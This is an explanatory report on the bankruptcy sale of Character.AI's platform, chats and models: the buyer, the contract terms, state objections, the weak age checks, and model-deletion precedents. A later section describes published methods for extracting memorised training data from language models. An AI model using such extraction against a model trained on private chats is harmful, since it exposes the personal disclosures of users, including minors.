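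The Illinois Attorney General also lists the risk scores of flagged users among the data for sale, but does not explain what the scores measure. They could concern self-harm, age, rule-breaking or something else. Whatever they measure, they add to the privacy problem posed by the chats, because a buyer could use them to sort people in seconds without reading millions of conversations. Each score is also the company's judgment of a person who has probably never seen it and can't correct it if it is wrong.

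The consent and opt-out records could benefit users, because a buyer that knows who refused targeted advertising can respect that choice without having to ask everyone again. But the records alone don't oblige the buyer to follow those choices, so the benefit depends on the other terms of the sale.

Removing names before the transfer would give users only limited protection. The states argue that a chat history can reveal enough about a person's job, home life and location to identify them, and that the usual methods of anonymising data are impossible in such cases. This seems right for long conversations. Someone who tells a chatbot that they teach chemistry in a small town and have just separated from the school's head could be identified by anyone who lives there.

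### How many people the sale affects

Reports give several user figures, which count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | People worldwide who use the platform in a month | The U.S. Trustee, to the bankruptcy court |
| More than 20 million | Monthly active users | The states, in their notice of 14 October |
| More than 21.6 million | US accounts created by 13 March 2025 | The company's records, as Kentucky's complaint cites them |
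| More than 2.1 million | US accounts in that total with a declared age under 18 | The same records |

The two monthly figures conflict, because both are presented as current. The most likely explanation is that the states used an older number, perhaps from before the company ended open-ended chats for minors in 2025. Neither figure measures how many people's conversations would be sold, since the archive also includes former users' chats.

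The account figure is closer to what people want to know, but it is out of date. It leaves out all accounts opened in the almost 21 months before the sale hearing and may include accounts since deleted. It also leaves out users in other countries, although the schedule of assets refers to users' data in general. The number of accounts for sale worldwide could therefore be much higher than 21.6 million.

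Some people open two or three accounts, so the Illinois release slightly overstates the number of people when its subheading refers to "21 Million Users' Conversations". Excluding the accounts declared as under 18 would leave about 19.5 million US accounts, based on the March 2025 count.

### Who is behind Smirks and Pangs

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition was formed in Delaware on 13 November, the day before Character Technologies chose it as the stalking horse bidder. Buyers often form a new company for a purchase to keep the deal's debts and risks away from their other businesses. But a day-old company has no record of handling personal data, so nobody could judge this one without knowing who owned it.

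On 19 November Character Technologies asked the court to keep the name of the buyer's financial sponsor confidential. It argued that the name was "commercially sensitive" and that publishing it could expose the sponsor's investment strategy and make it harder for it to compete in AI, according to Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

The company had an interest in keeping the sponsor's name secret, since a bidder that fears exposure may drop out, and at the time the company had announced no other offer for the platform. But its argument also gave users a reason to want the name, because a sponsor with an AI strategy to protect might have uses for their conversations beyond running Character.AI.

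Judge Shannon made disclosure a condition of approving the bidder, and the company identified Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that Octave Fund I, a venture fund managed by Octave Advisors, wholly owns the buyer.

Now that Octave has been named as the fund's manager, the ombudsman can ask it what it plans to do with the chats and what other AI businesses it owns. But the disclosure doesn't identify the fund's investors. The Illinois Attorney General says the contract allows foreign investors whose names the buyer would share only with Character Technologies.

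The company also told the court that the buyer had no connection to it except those arising from the sale agreement. The states question this because the buyer is to hire the company's top lawyer. The exception may cover the job, since the agreement requires the hiring. But a senior lawyer at a company selling its assets has a conflict of interest if the buyer is also their next employer, and the judge has good reason to ask what part that person played in choosing the bidder.

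### What the contract would mean for one user

The company published a template contract for bidders on 5 November, with a blank price and "as-is" terms, meaning the buyer takes the assets in whatever condition they are in. According to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026), the template omitted all nine conditions that the states had listed in October. The version that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November added a $1 million deposit and several statements about privacy, and moved the final date for completing the deal from 17 to 31 December.

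Ana, an invented user, illustrates how the terms would work. In 2024, as an adult, she spent several months telling a therapist character about her marriage and panic attacks. She then stopped using the app but never deleted her account.

The company makes representations, which are statements of fact in a contract, to the buyer about privacy consents, age checks, minors and its dealings with state attorneys general. If a representation turns out to be false, a buyer can usually refuse to complete the deal or seek compensation. These representations expire when the sale closes, Rijo reports.

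Ana loses no rights directly. The company made these promises to Smirks and Pangs, so she could never have enforced them, and their expiry doesn't cancel the privacy policy she signed up under. It affects her indirectly, by leaving the buyer little reason to investigate whether the company had valid consent for her chats. If the buyer discovers in February that the company never did, it can't recover any money under the expired promises and might have to delete something it has paid for. Such terms are common in bankruptcy sales because the seller plans to distribute the proceeds to its creditors and can't hold money back for later claims.

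The contract requires a court order that allows chats and account data to move to the buyer without anyone else's further consent. Ana's conversations would go to the buyer on the closing date whether or not she had heard of the sale. If she opened the app in January, her account would probably look much as she had left it.

This clause rules out asking users for permission before the transfer, the strongest protection that the ombudsman in the 23andMe bankruptcy proposed. Under his second option, the buyer receives the data but can't use a person's data until that person agrees. This option would conflict with the contract only if the buyer refused to accept it.

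The court order must also find that the buyer isn't liable for "any user interactions" with Character.AI before the sale closes. Suppose the therapist character had told Ana before then to stop taking her medication, and she became seriously ill. She couldn't sue the new owner. She could still make a claim against the bankrupt company, but she would compete with its other creditors for whatever money there is.

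A buyer wants this clause because families have sued Character.AI over suicides and self-harm, and few investors would pay for the platform if they had to take on an unknown number of similar cases. The clause is harder to defend if the buyer uses it to excuse its own conduct. If the buyer leaked Ana's 2024 chats in 2027, for example, the leak would be new conduct even though it involved old interactions. The clause is most naturally read as covering harm from the original conversations, not the buyer's later handling of them. Saying so in the sale order would prevent a dispute.

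Under the contract, the order must not impose obligations that the buyer hasn't agreed to. This may be the most important clause for Ana, because the contract contains almost nothing to protect her after closing. According to Hong, it doesn't require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections, and it doesn't restrict how the buyer uses or transfers the data. The Illinois Attorney General adds that the buyer could transfer the data to an affiliate or a later owner without having to notify users, regulators or the judge.

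Ordinary law would still protect Ana. If she lives in a state with a general privacy statute, such as California, she may have a legal right to have her data deleted, and a contract between two companies can't remove that right. The buyer would also have to follow any privacy policy it published. But if her state has no such statute, she would depend largely on the buyer's own promises, and the buyer could write a new policy with weaker ones.

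Her safest choice is to delete the account before the sale closes, as about one in eight 23andMe customers did. That works only if she learns of the sale in time and the company erases her conversations.

### The auction

Smirks and Pangs first offered $10 million in cash and won with $24.7 million in cash plus more than $7 million in non-cash consideration. The company's announcement doesn't itemise the non-cash part, which may include debts that the buyer agrees to take on. The November offer already included "cure costs", the overdue bills that a buyer pays to take over a bankrupt company's contracts.

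Immersive Holdings is the backup bidder and can buy the platform if the first sale doesn't close. The company hasn't announced how much Immersive offered. If another bidder had won, Smirks and Pangs would have received a termination payment of $350,000, or 3.5% of its original offer.

The higher price is good for creditors, but it is weak evidence of what the buyer wants. The whole bid comes to about $1.50 for each of the 21.6 million US accounts, and that also pays for the models, brand, apps and patents. It equals roughly six months of revenue at the company's best monthly rate. An investor might pay that much because it thought it could cut costs and run the service at a profit, or because it mainly wanted the archive. The promises the buyer is willing to make about old conversations are better evidence of its plans.

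Besides the price, two terms have changed since the contract was signed on 16 November. The company says the buyer will no longer receive the accounts or data of under-18 users, and the number of contracts being transferred has risen from 55 to 58, according to The News International. In its announcement, the company mentions no change to the clauses on consent, liability or new duties, but says that Smirks and Pangs is "committed to maintaining" Character.AI's safety and privacy standards. A statement like that in a press release is much harder to enforce than a term in a court order, but it gives the judge reason to ask why the order shouldn't include those standards if the buyer means to keep them.

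### What the judge can decide

As of 6 December, the court has not ruled on the sale, so headlines calling Character.AI "sold" are premature. Judge Shannon has approved the bidding rules and Smirks and Pangs as the stalking horse bidder, but those decisions only set up the auction.

At the hearing on 7 and 8 December, the judge can approve a deal as written, approve it with conditions, refuse it or postpone the decision. The deals are separate, so the judge could approve Disney's licence without approving the transfer of users' chats.

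Judge Shannon can set conditions on the sale, but can't rewrite the contract and force Smirks and Pangs to buy on the new terms. The contract depends on a particular kind of court order, and Shannon decides what that order says. If the order required the buyer to delete abandoned accounts, for example, the buyer could accept the condition or withdraw on the grounds that the order didn't meet the contract's requirements. Lawyers usually negotiate such conditions before the judge signs the order. RadioShack's buyer agreed to take less customer data this way in 2015, in a sale that Shannon also approved.

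The auction has probably strengthened the judge's position. In mid-November, Smirks and Pangs was the only announced bidder for the platform, so driving it away could have meant a shutdown. Immersive is now the backup bidder, although it may want similar protections. Smirks and Pangs has also shown that it values the platform at far more than $10 million, so it is less likely to leave over a modest condition.

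Delay is still expensive, because the company loses about $2 million a week and receives the buyer's cash only when the sale closes. A short postponement to settle the privacy terms would cost much less than the $14.7 million in cash that the auction added to the price, but the company would need enough money to operate until the sale closed.

The bidding timetable limits what objectors can raise. Under the court's notice, general objections to the sale were due on 18 November, the same day that the U.S. Trustee named the ombudsman and before the company revealed Octave's role. After the auction, parties can object to how the company ran it and to changes in a stalking horse's contract, but they can't object to the winner itself if it was a stalking horse, as both winners were. An ordinary user who first heard of Octave in late November may therefore have no formal way to object to it as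 the buyer, unless the judge allows more time. The ombudsman has more freedom, because the Bankruptcy Code gives her a right to be heard at the hearing.

An objector who loses would have to act quickly. Section 363(m) of the Code generally protects a sale to a good-faith buyer even if a higher court later overturns the approval, unless a court has paused the sale during the appeal. The company expects to close the sale on about 31 December, so an objector would have a little over three weeks after the hearing to get a pause. California sought a pause in the 23andMe case but didn't get one.

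## The states' objection and the company's answer

In November, 42 attorneys general asked Judge Shannon to reject the sale of the Character.AI platform, or at least to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from it. The company answered on 2 December that the buyer would run the platform and would receive no data from under-18 accounts. This probably addresses only part of the objection, because the company can exclude data only from users it knows are minors.

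### The nine conditions

The states had tried to settle their safety and privacy complaints before the bankruptcy, but "could not reach agreement" with the company, as Bot Mutiny reports. Their notice of 14 October set nine conditions for a sale:

1. Age checks must not rely only on the birthdate a user types in.
2. The owner must restrict minors' open-ended chats. The company already does this, but voluntarily.
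3. Characters that hold themselves out as therapists, doctors or attorneys must go.
4. The platform must have safeguards for users in crisis.
5. The owner must run a privacy programme, which normally means written rules for handling personal data and staff responsible for them.
6. Advertising opt-outs must cover the whole account, so that someone who opts out on a phone doesn't have to do it again on a laptop.
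7. The owner must not train or fine-tune models on chats "beyond the uses to which consumers and parents validly consented".
8. All users must get a chance to delete their data before any sale.
9. The owner must stop making misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human.

Most of these conditions are rules for running a chatbot service, so in October the states were evidently not trying to close it. Only the chance for users to delete their data has to come before the sale. That is also one of the easiest conditions to meet, since the company could email users a link. Removing the therapist characters would lose the company more goodwill, because some people rely on them.

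The template contract that the company published for bidders on 5 November contained none of the nine terms in the states' notice. The company did not have to include them, because the notice was neither a court order nor a formal objection. The template also had to suit bidders for any of the assets outside Disney's licence, and a rule about therapist characters would make no sense in a contract to buy nine patents.

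Rijo reports that under the template, objections and investigations by attorneys general do not count as a "material adverse effect", the contract term for a setback serious enough to let the buyer withdraw. The company's lawyers had apparently expected the states to object and wanted to stop bidders from using an objection to withdraw. A seller looking for the highest price had good reason to leave new duties out of the contract and make the states ask the judge for them.

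### What the states asked for in November

The states filed an objection on 20 November. They asked the judge to reject the terms of the deal with Smirks and Pangs and, at minimum, to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information, according to Hong. They were most concerned about chats that "either were created when they were minors or contain sensitive data". They also asked the judge to exclude AI models trained on sensitive data.

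Under that wording, a chat counts as a minor's if its author was under 18 when they wrote it, even if they are now 22.

"Sensitive data" covers adults too, but it is harder to define. The October notice mentioned mental-health disclosures and other statements about health. *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026) adds relationships and emotional struggles. Read broadly, these categories cover most of what people tell a companion chatbot, and excluding them all would leave many returning users with an empty history. A narrower rule might cover every chat with a character posing as a therapist or doctor, which the company could find without reading the messages.

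The states also wanted the judge to reject Smirks and Pangs as the lead bidder and refuse its $350,000 termination payment. Shannon approved the bidder on 24 November (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*), and the payment no longer mattered once the bidder won. The request to exclude data is still open. Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, said the states were urging the court "to change the terms of this auction" (Giella), so at least some of them would probably accept a sale on better terms.

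### Which laws the sale might break

The states argue that state law "bars the Debtor from selling" users' personal information. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the sale would also violate federal law. Some of the relevant laws apply to this sale much more clearly than others.

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) prohibits online services from knowingly collecting, using or disclosing personal information from children under 13 without notifying parents and getting their consent, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Giving a 12-year-old's chats to a buyer looks like a disclosure, and Kentucky alleges that the company never had the parents' consent.

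The company can reply that its service isn't meant for children under 13. But COPPA also covers services directed at children, even if the operator doesn't know a particular user's age, and *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) points out that the platform offers children's cartoon characters. Even if the states win that argument, COPPA doesn't protect teenagers who joined at 13 or later.

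About twenty states have general privacy laws. California's Consumer Privacy Act lets people see and delete the data a company holds about them and opt out of its sale. If a company knows a user is under 16, it needs permission to sell that user's data. A parent must give permission for a user under 13, while older users can give it themselves. The law also requires companies to use data consistently with the purposes they disclosed when they collected it, according to Spencer Fane.

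But under the same California law, a transfer in a bankruptcy isn't a "sale" if the buyer takes control of all or part of the business and keeps using the data lawfully. This exception covers teenagers' data as well as adults'. Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut have similar exceptions.

These exceptions seriously weaken the states' broadest claim. A buyer who takes over a working platform could rely on them much more easily than one who wants only the archive, so the company's insistence that it isn't selling to a data buyer is a legal argument as well as public relations.

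The states have a better argument under their consumer protection laws, which ban unfair and deceptive business practices. According to Constantin, the states quote Character.AI's privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The winning bid includes $24.7 million in cash.

The company could answer that "sell" has the same technical meaning there as in California's statute, and that the policy separately allowed disclosure in a sale of the business. That may satisfy a privacy lawyer, but deception usually depends on what a reasonable customer would have understood, and few customers know that the legal definition of a sale excludes bankruptcies. If the line was in the policy on the filing date, it also supports the U.S. Trustee's argument that the Bankruptcy Code required an ombudsman, because it reads much more like a prohibition than anything in the business-transfer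 clause.

The states also invoke companion-chatbot laws, which regulate chatbots designed for ongoing personal relationships. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to disclose that a chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. New York has similar rules on suicide and disclosure. More states' chatbot laws take effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the planned closing, according to AiSeek's *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026), an automated news summary.

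The states say the platform itself "cannot be transferred without the safeguards" these laws require. This seems a weak reason to block the sale, since whoever runs the chatbots must obey the laws even if the sale order doesn't mention them. The objection does justify asking whether the buyer will have the staff to comply, because most of the current employees may go to Disney.

### Why bankruptcy does not suspend these laws

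Bonta said "bankruptcy should not be used to sidestep these consumer protections". Federal law mostly supports him. Under 28 U.S.C. § 959(b), a company in Chapter 11 must operate its property according to valid state law, although courts disagree about how far this applies to a company that is only liquidating. A free and clear sale doesn't let the buyer break privacy law afterwards. In the 23andMe case, the judge rejected the idea that a permissive privacy policy exempts a bankrupt company from state law.

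The states press these laws harder against some buyers than others. In the 23andMe case, 17 states and the District of Columbia accepted the sale to TTAM partly because they didn't regard TTAM, which 23andMe's founder led, as a true third party, according to Privacy Daily's *Nearly 20 States Bless 23andMe Sale After New Buyer Announced* (2025). Smirks and Pangs can't make that argument, because the company says it had no earlier connection to the buyer.

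### The company's answer

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company denied that the deal was "a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said that Smirks and Pangs is buying the platform to run it, and that the data will move so that users can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories "without interruption". It also said that no under-18 accounts or associated data will go to the buyer.

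The company's answer is stronger than the headlines about auctioning children's chats suggest. A chatbot service can't keep its users without their accounts, just as a dental practice can't keep its patients without their files. The deal also resembles the sales that ombudsmen have usually accepted since Toysmart. In their nine conditions, the states themselves assume that somebody will run the platform.

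The company has also made a concession since November by excluding minors' chats from the sale. If it carries this out properly, the buyer won't get the chats the states were most worried about. But the company didn't explain how it would decide which accounts belong to minors.

### A 13-year-old who registered as 19

Leo, an invented user, signed up in December 2024, when he was 13, and entered a birthdate that made him 19. He told a character about being bullied at school. He lost interest in the summer of 2025 but never deleted his account. He is now 15, but the birthdate on his account makes him 21.

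The exclusion literally covers Leo, because he is a user under 18. In practice, the company can leave out only the accounts it has identified as minors', and Leo entered a birthdate that indicates he is an adult. For the same reason, the states' count of 2.1 million minors' accounts doesn't include his.

The company's age checks might have identified Leo as a minor if he had stayed. In October 2025 it announced an age-assurance system to help verify users' ages and place them in the right age groups, according to Fortune (2025). Its ban on open-ended chats for minors took effect by 25 November. Leo had already left, so his account would have remained listed as an adult's unless the company also checked inactive accounts.

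The checks may also miss some minors who stayed. The states told the court that the ban works only for users the company accurately identifies as minors, and that users can get around it. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the ban applies only to people who report being under 18.

According to the states, minors used the platform widely "without adequate age verification from 2022 through 2025", so the company probably recorded a significant amount of their data as adults'. Most of the errors are probably in that direction, because a child can gain access by claiming to be 19, while few adults have a reason to claim to be 13. Even if only 2% of the roughly 19.5 million US accounts whose holders said they were adults belonged to minors, the exclusion would miss 390,000 accounts. At 10%, it would miss almost 2 million, nearly as many as it is known to cover.

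Users who gave their real age may not be protected either. A girl who registered honestly at 16 in 2023 is now 19. If "under-18 users" means people who are under 18 today, her account would transfer, along with everything she wrote at 16. The states' objection would keep those chats out of the sale because it goes by her age when she wrote them. Many of the 2.1 million accounts could be in the same position, since the count dates from March 2025 and anyone who was then older than about 16 and a quarter has since turned 18. The ombudsman should ask the company to clarify which age it means, which would take one sentence.

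To protect Leo, the company could hold back every account whose owner hasn't passed an age check, then release it when the owner does. That would be a nuisance for adults, and uploading identity documents creates its own privacy risk. The company could instead have software search the chats for signs of childhood, such as talk of eighth grade, but that would mean analysing the private conversations it was trying to protect, and it would miss children who never mentioned school. Holding back only the inactive accounts that haven't passed an age check seems the better compromise, because it wouldn't affect anyone who still uses the app.

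### What happens to the excluded chats

Chats that don't go to Smirks and Pangs will stay with Character Technologies, which by January may have no platform and few employees. The company hasn't explained what it will do with those chats. Its promise covers only this buyer, so the promise alone wouldn't prevent a later sale to someone else. An archive of children's conversations could also be less secure at a company that has stopped operating.

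Deleting the chats immediately would destroy the best evidence of what the company's chatbots told children. Kentucky is suing the company and many other states are investigating it, and a company facing lawsuits generally has to keep relevant evidence. Jones notes that it is still unclear whether Sewell Setzer's chats remain in the company's data.

The judge could deal with both problems by ordering a custodian to hold the excluded chats, use them only for the legal cases and destroy them when the cases end. COPPA's rules support this approach for children under 13, because a service may keep their data only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose for which it was collected. Teenagers who value their old conversations could have a chance to download them first.

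### What adults gain

Adults who still use Character.AI benefit because the platform keeps running, but the exclusion gives adults no extra privacy. Ana, the invented user who told a therapist character about her marriage and panic attacks, was an adult at the time, so her chats would go to the buyer.

The company says the buyer will maintain the privacy standards "that Character.ai has upheld". Those standards allowed the company to train models on Ana's chats and disclose her information in a sale, so keeping them would leave her no better off. She would gain more from the states' request to exclude sensitive data, but the company's 2 December answer did not address it.

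### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Users who want privacy | Creditors | Users who want to keep their chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the sale | The buyer gets nothing, but the archive stays with a failing company | They lose a bid of more than $32 million unless the parties renegotiate or another buyer steps in | They may lose the whole platform |
| Postpone the sale | They have more time to learn of it and delete their accounts | They bear about $2 million a week in losses, and the buyer may leave | Little changes if the company's money lasts |
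| Exclude minors' and sensitive chats | It works well for chats the company identifies correctly | Minors' chats probably cost little, but sensitive chats could cost much more | They lose the excluded chats |
| Require opt-in | It protects even people who never hear of the sale | The price may fall, because many people won't reply | They keep their chats if they agree |
| Offer deletion before the sale | It helps those who hear in time | The cost is small | They can ignore the offer |
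| Bind the buyer to the old policy | It does little, because the policy was permissive | The cost is small | They keep their chats |

The buyer loses relatively little by excluding minors' accounts, because known minors can't hold open-ended chats on the platform anyway. That may be why the company agreed to exclude them before the hearing. Excluding adults' sensitive chats would be much more disruptive, because people often come back for those conversations.

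Binding the buyer to the old policy would give users only limited protection, because the clause the company relies on today, which ConductAtlas reproduces, would let the buyer "disclose certain information" if it later sold the business. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026) reports that Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, complained that nothing would stop the buyer from "selling it again". That would still be largely true under the old policy. The sale order would protect users better if it required the buyer to honour deletion requests, get consent before training on old chats and notify users before transferring them again.

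Jones argues that the sale should be postponed because the company may have had no legal right to collect or use some of what it is selling. The creditors reply that speed is part of what makes a bankruptcy sale valuable. Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, describes such sales as faster than those outside bankruptcy. But it also says that the value of AI assets is likely to depend on what the company owns and what the buyer can do with them, so an unanswered question about consent can also lower the price. A week's delay to answer that question might be worth $2 million. A delay past 31 December is riskier, because that is the contract's final date and the buyer might use the delay to leave or ask for a lower price.

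Opt-in and deletion work best together. The company could email every user a deletion link before the closing. The sale order could then bar the buyer from using anyone's old chats without consent, as the 23andMe ombudsman proposed, and set a deadline for deleting the chats of users who don't consent. This would protect Leo and Ana without anyone having to determine their ages or what they wrote about.

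Smirks and Pangs would have to agree to change its contract, but if it is buying the platform to run it, as the company says, it should be able to accept these terms.

### If no sale goes through

If the judge refuses the sale and no other buyer comes forward, the platform will probably close. Disney's $20 million would cover only about ten weeks of losses, even if the creditors let the company spend it that way.

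A sudden closure would hurt some of the people the states want to protect, because some users depend emotionally on their characters and could lose them, along with years of conversation. Closing the platform also wouldn't make the chats private. The company would still own the archive and owe its creditors, and the data might be its most valuable remaining asset. State privacy laws would restrict a sale of the archive alone more tightly than a sale of the whole business, because the exceptions for business takeovers would be harder to use, but somebody would still have to enforce those laws.

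The company has an interest in stressing this danger, which is smaller now that the platform has a backup bidder. If Shannon refused the current terms and explained what he would accept, the parties would more likely renegotiate than let the platform close. The News International reports that the states were still objecting on 3 December. But their minimum demand is exclusion, which Shannon could grant and still approve the sale.

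## AI models trained on users' conversations

Smirks and Pangs would receive the platform and its models, which Character.AI trained on users' conversations. Leaving a conversation out of the sale doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, so the buyer could receive traces of what minors wrote even though the deal excludes their accounts. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* makes no exception for models trained on minors' chats, although the states have asked the judge for one.

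### How a conversation becomes training data

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word, or part of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, often billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. To train a model on conversations, a developer copies them from the live service, filters out what it doesn't want, and splits the rest into examples. For each example, the training software compares the model's prediction with the word that came next in the conversation, then changes the weights slightly to make that word more likely.

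Suppose a 14-year-old named Maya told a chatbot that her brother hit her, and it replied, "I'm sorry your brother hits you, Maya." Some developers train a model to predict every word of such a conversation, including the user's, while others train it to predict only the chatbot's replies. The second method teaches the model less of Maya's own wording, but the model can still learn her name and what her brother did, because the reply repeats both.

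By then her words may exist in several places.

| Where Maya's words may be | Would excluding her account remove them? |
|---|---|
| The chat history in her account | Yes |
| Datasets that the company prepared for training | Only if the company finds her examples and deletes them |
| The weights of a model trained on those datasets | No |
| Any copy of that model that the company licensed to somebody else | No |

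According to Jones, the company is offering training datasets for sale as well as models and private conversations. It has promised to hold back under-18 accounts and "their associated data", which could include training examples taken from those accounts. But developers often remove names and account numbers before training, which protects users from anyone who reads the dataset and also makes a particular minor's examples hard to find later. The sale order could settle whether the promise covers these examples by mentioning training datasets explicitly.

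Six leading AI developers all trained on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely, according to a comparison of their privacy documents described in Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*. Character.AI and its investors once advertised this kind of training, calling the company a "closed-loop" AI maker because it could keep collecting what users typed and feeding it back into its model, according to Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*.

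### What a model keeps

Most of what a model learns from a conversation is general, such as how teenagers write or what a comforting reply sounds like. The model can also memorise passages, meaning it can reproduce them word for word. Memorisation is more common in larger models and for text repeated many times in the training data.

There are two basic ways to recover memorised text. One is to give the model the opening of a known passage and see whether it produces the rest. The other, which requires no knowledge of the data, is to generate a large amount of text with the model and look for passages to which it assigns unusually high probability. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) used the second method on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They checked 1,800 suspicious passages and confirmed that 604 came from the training data. These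 included names, phone numbers and online chats, some of which appeared in only one training document.

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) used the first method in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They gave models 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a book and calculated the probability that each model would produce the next 50 exactly. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce such passages at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the figure was 0.13%.

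A private conversation is more like the obscure novel, because it hasn't been copied across the internet. That suggests a model would memorise only a small part of what users wrote, although a small part of an archive this size could still be a lot of text. Models may also memorise chats at a higher rate than novels, because a company that adapts a model to its own service often trains it on the same data several times, and a user who tells a character the same story every night repeats it in the data.

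Selling the models makes it easier for the buyer to extract training data from them. An ordinary user can only type messages and read the replies, and the company can block anyone who sends suspicious requests. A buyer with the weights can calculate the probability a model assigns to any sentence and make as many attempts as it likes.

Rijo reports that the Consumer Federation of America wrote in its November letter to the judge that users' chats are built into the company's language models. Jones warns that deleting conversations wouldn't prove that the models no longer contain them. Both are right about language models in general, but neither presents a test of Character.AI's models, so it is unclear how much of the chats they have memorised.

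Memorisation adds little to the immediate privacy risk for most adults, because the buyer would receive their chats anyway. It matters more for minors like Maya, because the models and datasets may be the only way the buyer could obtain their words. It would matter for everyone if the buyer later licensed the models to other companies or published the weights.

### What is known about Character.AI's models

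Character.AI built its own models at first, but by 2025 it relied on open models from DeepSeek, Meta and others, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*.

If the company adapted an open model, it could discard the adaptation, return to the public version and train it again on different data. Starting again would be much harder with a model the company built itself, because the company might have used conversations at every stage. The list of assets for Smirks and Pangs covers all the AI models and may include old ones the platform no longer uses. A buyer that only wants to run the service would lose little by deleting those.

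The company acknowledges that it trains on users' interactions. The open question is whether it had the right to use all of them.

The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that Character.AI lacked parents' consent for children under 13 and concealed its use of minors' disclosures. Kentucky also objects that the company reused old data to fine-tune its language model (train it further for a particular purpose). That objection could also apply to adults who wrote their messages before the company told them about such training. Kentucky wants money and an order changing the company's practices, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. It has not yet proved any of its allegations in court.

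The company told its buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from, and these may be the best evidence. Good records could narrow the dispute considerably. They might show that the company trained one model only on adults' chats from 2026 and another on everyone's chats from 2023, in which case the judge would have no reason to treat the two alike. But the company vouched for the records only "in material respects", which allows for gaps. The records also can't correct false birthdates, so a model listed as trained on adults' chats may have been trained on children's chats too.

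### Orders to delete models

Model deletion is an order to destroy an AI model built with unlawfully obtained data. Lawyers also call it algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with making a wrongdoer give up illegal profits. A company ordered to delete only the data could keep the product it had built from it. The states cited two FTC cases in their November objection.

The first concerned Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photos. Between September 2017 and August 2019, the company allegedly combined users' photos with millions of public images to develop facial recognition, which it used in the app and sold to other businesses (Millar and Marshall). According to the FTC, it also told users that deactivating their accounts would permanently delete their photos, but kept the photos until at least October 2019. The agency accused Everalbum of deceiving its users.

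Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts and the facial data of people who hadn't consented to its use. It also had to delete any model it had developed "in whole or in part" from photos it used without permission, as Singer and Goodyear explain in *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data*. This requirement applied even if the model was built mostly from public images.

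The second case involved Kurbo, a weight-loss app run by WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, that collected health information from children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that WW and Kurbo violated COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, by failing to properly notify parents and get their consent, and that they kept children's data indefinitely unless a parent asked them to delete it. The 2022 settlement was the first in which the FTC required companies to delete algorithms over a COPPA violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*.

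WW and Kurbo had to destroy the improperly collected data unless parents later consented to its use. They also had 90 days to destroy every model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with personal information collected from children through Kurbo, and had to confirm this in a sworn statement (*FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Childrens Personal Information*, 2022). Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) adds that the companies could not benefit from the data they had already collected.

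Under the same test, a Character.AI model trained on millions of adults' conversations could have to be deleted because its training data included one 12-year-old's chats, used without a parent's consent. The test suits the FTC because the agency doesn't have to prove how much any one person's data contributed to a model, but the result is the same however small that contribution was.

Kurbo is the closer precedent for the children's chats, and Everalbum for the therapist characters that promised confidentiality. But both companies agreed to their orders, so neither case shows that a court would impose deletion on a company that fought it. In both cases, the FTC was also dealing with the company that had built the models rather than a buyer that had acquired them in bankruptcy.

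The pharmacy chain Rite Aid was in Chapter 11 in December 2023 when it settled FTC allegations that its facial recognition cameras had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely shoplifters. It agreed to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them, subject to the bankruptcy court's approval. The settlement shows that model deletion is possible in Chapter 11 if a regulator negotiates it. Deletion would be harder for Character.AI, whose business depends on its models, than it was for Rite Aid, whose business was selling medicine.

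### The European opinion

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, took a more flexible position in December 2024 when it answered questions from Ireland's regulator about models developed with unlawfully processed personal data. According to Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed* (2024), the board said that regulators could issue a fine, temporarily restrict processing, or order a company to delete some or all of the data. They could also order it to delete the model itself, depending on the facts, whether deletion would be proportionate and whether the company could retrain the model instead.

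The board also said that companies using a model built by someone else should consider where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found the original processing unlawful, according to Legal 500's *Processing of Personal Data in the Context of Artificial Intelligence Models*. If a buyer of Character.AI's models served European users, it would have good reason to read the records of the training data's origin before closing the purchase.

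A company can avoid much of this if it shows that the model is anonymous. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains that the unlawful training should then not affect the lawfulness of later use, as long as that use involves no personal data. The memorisation tests therefore matter legally, because it is hard to call a model anonymous if someone can get Maya's name and secret out of it.

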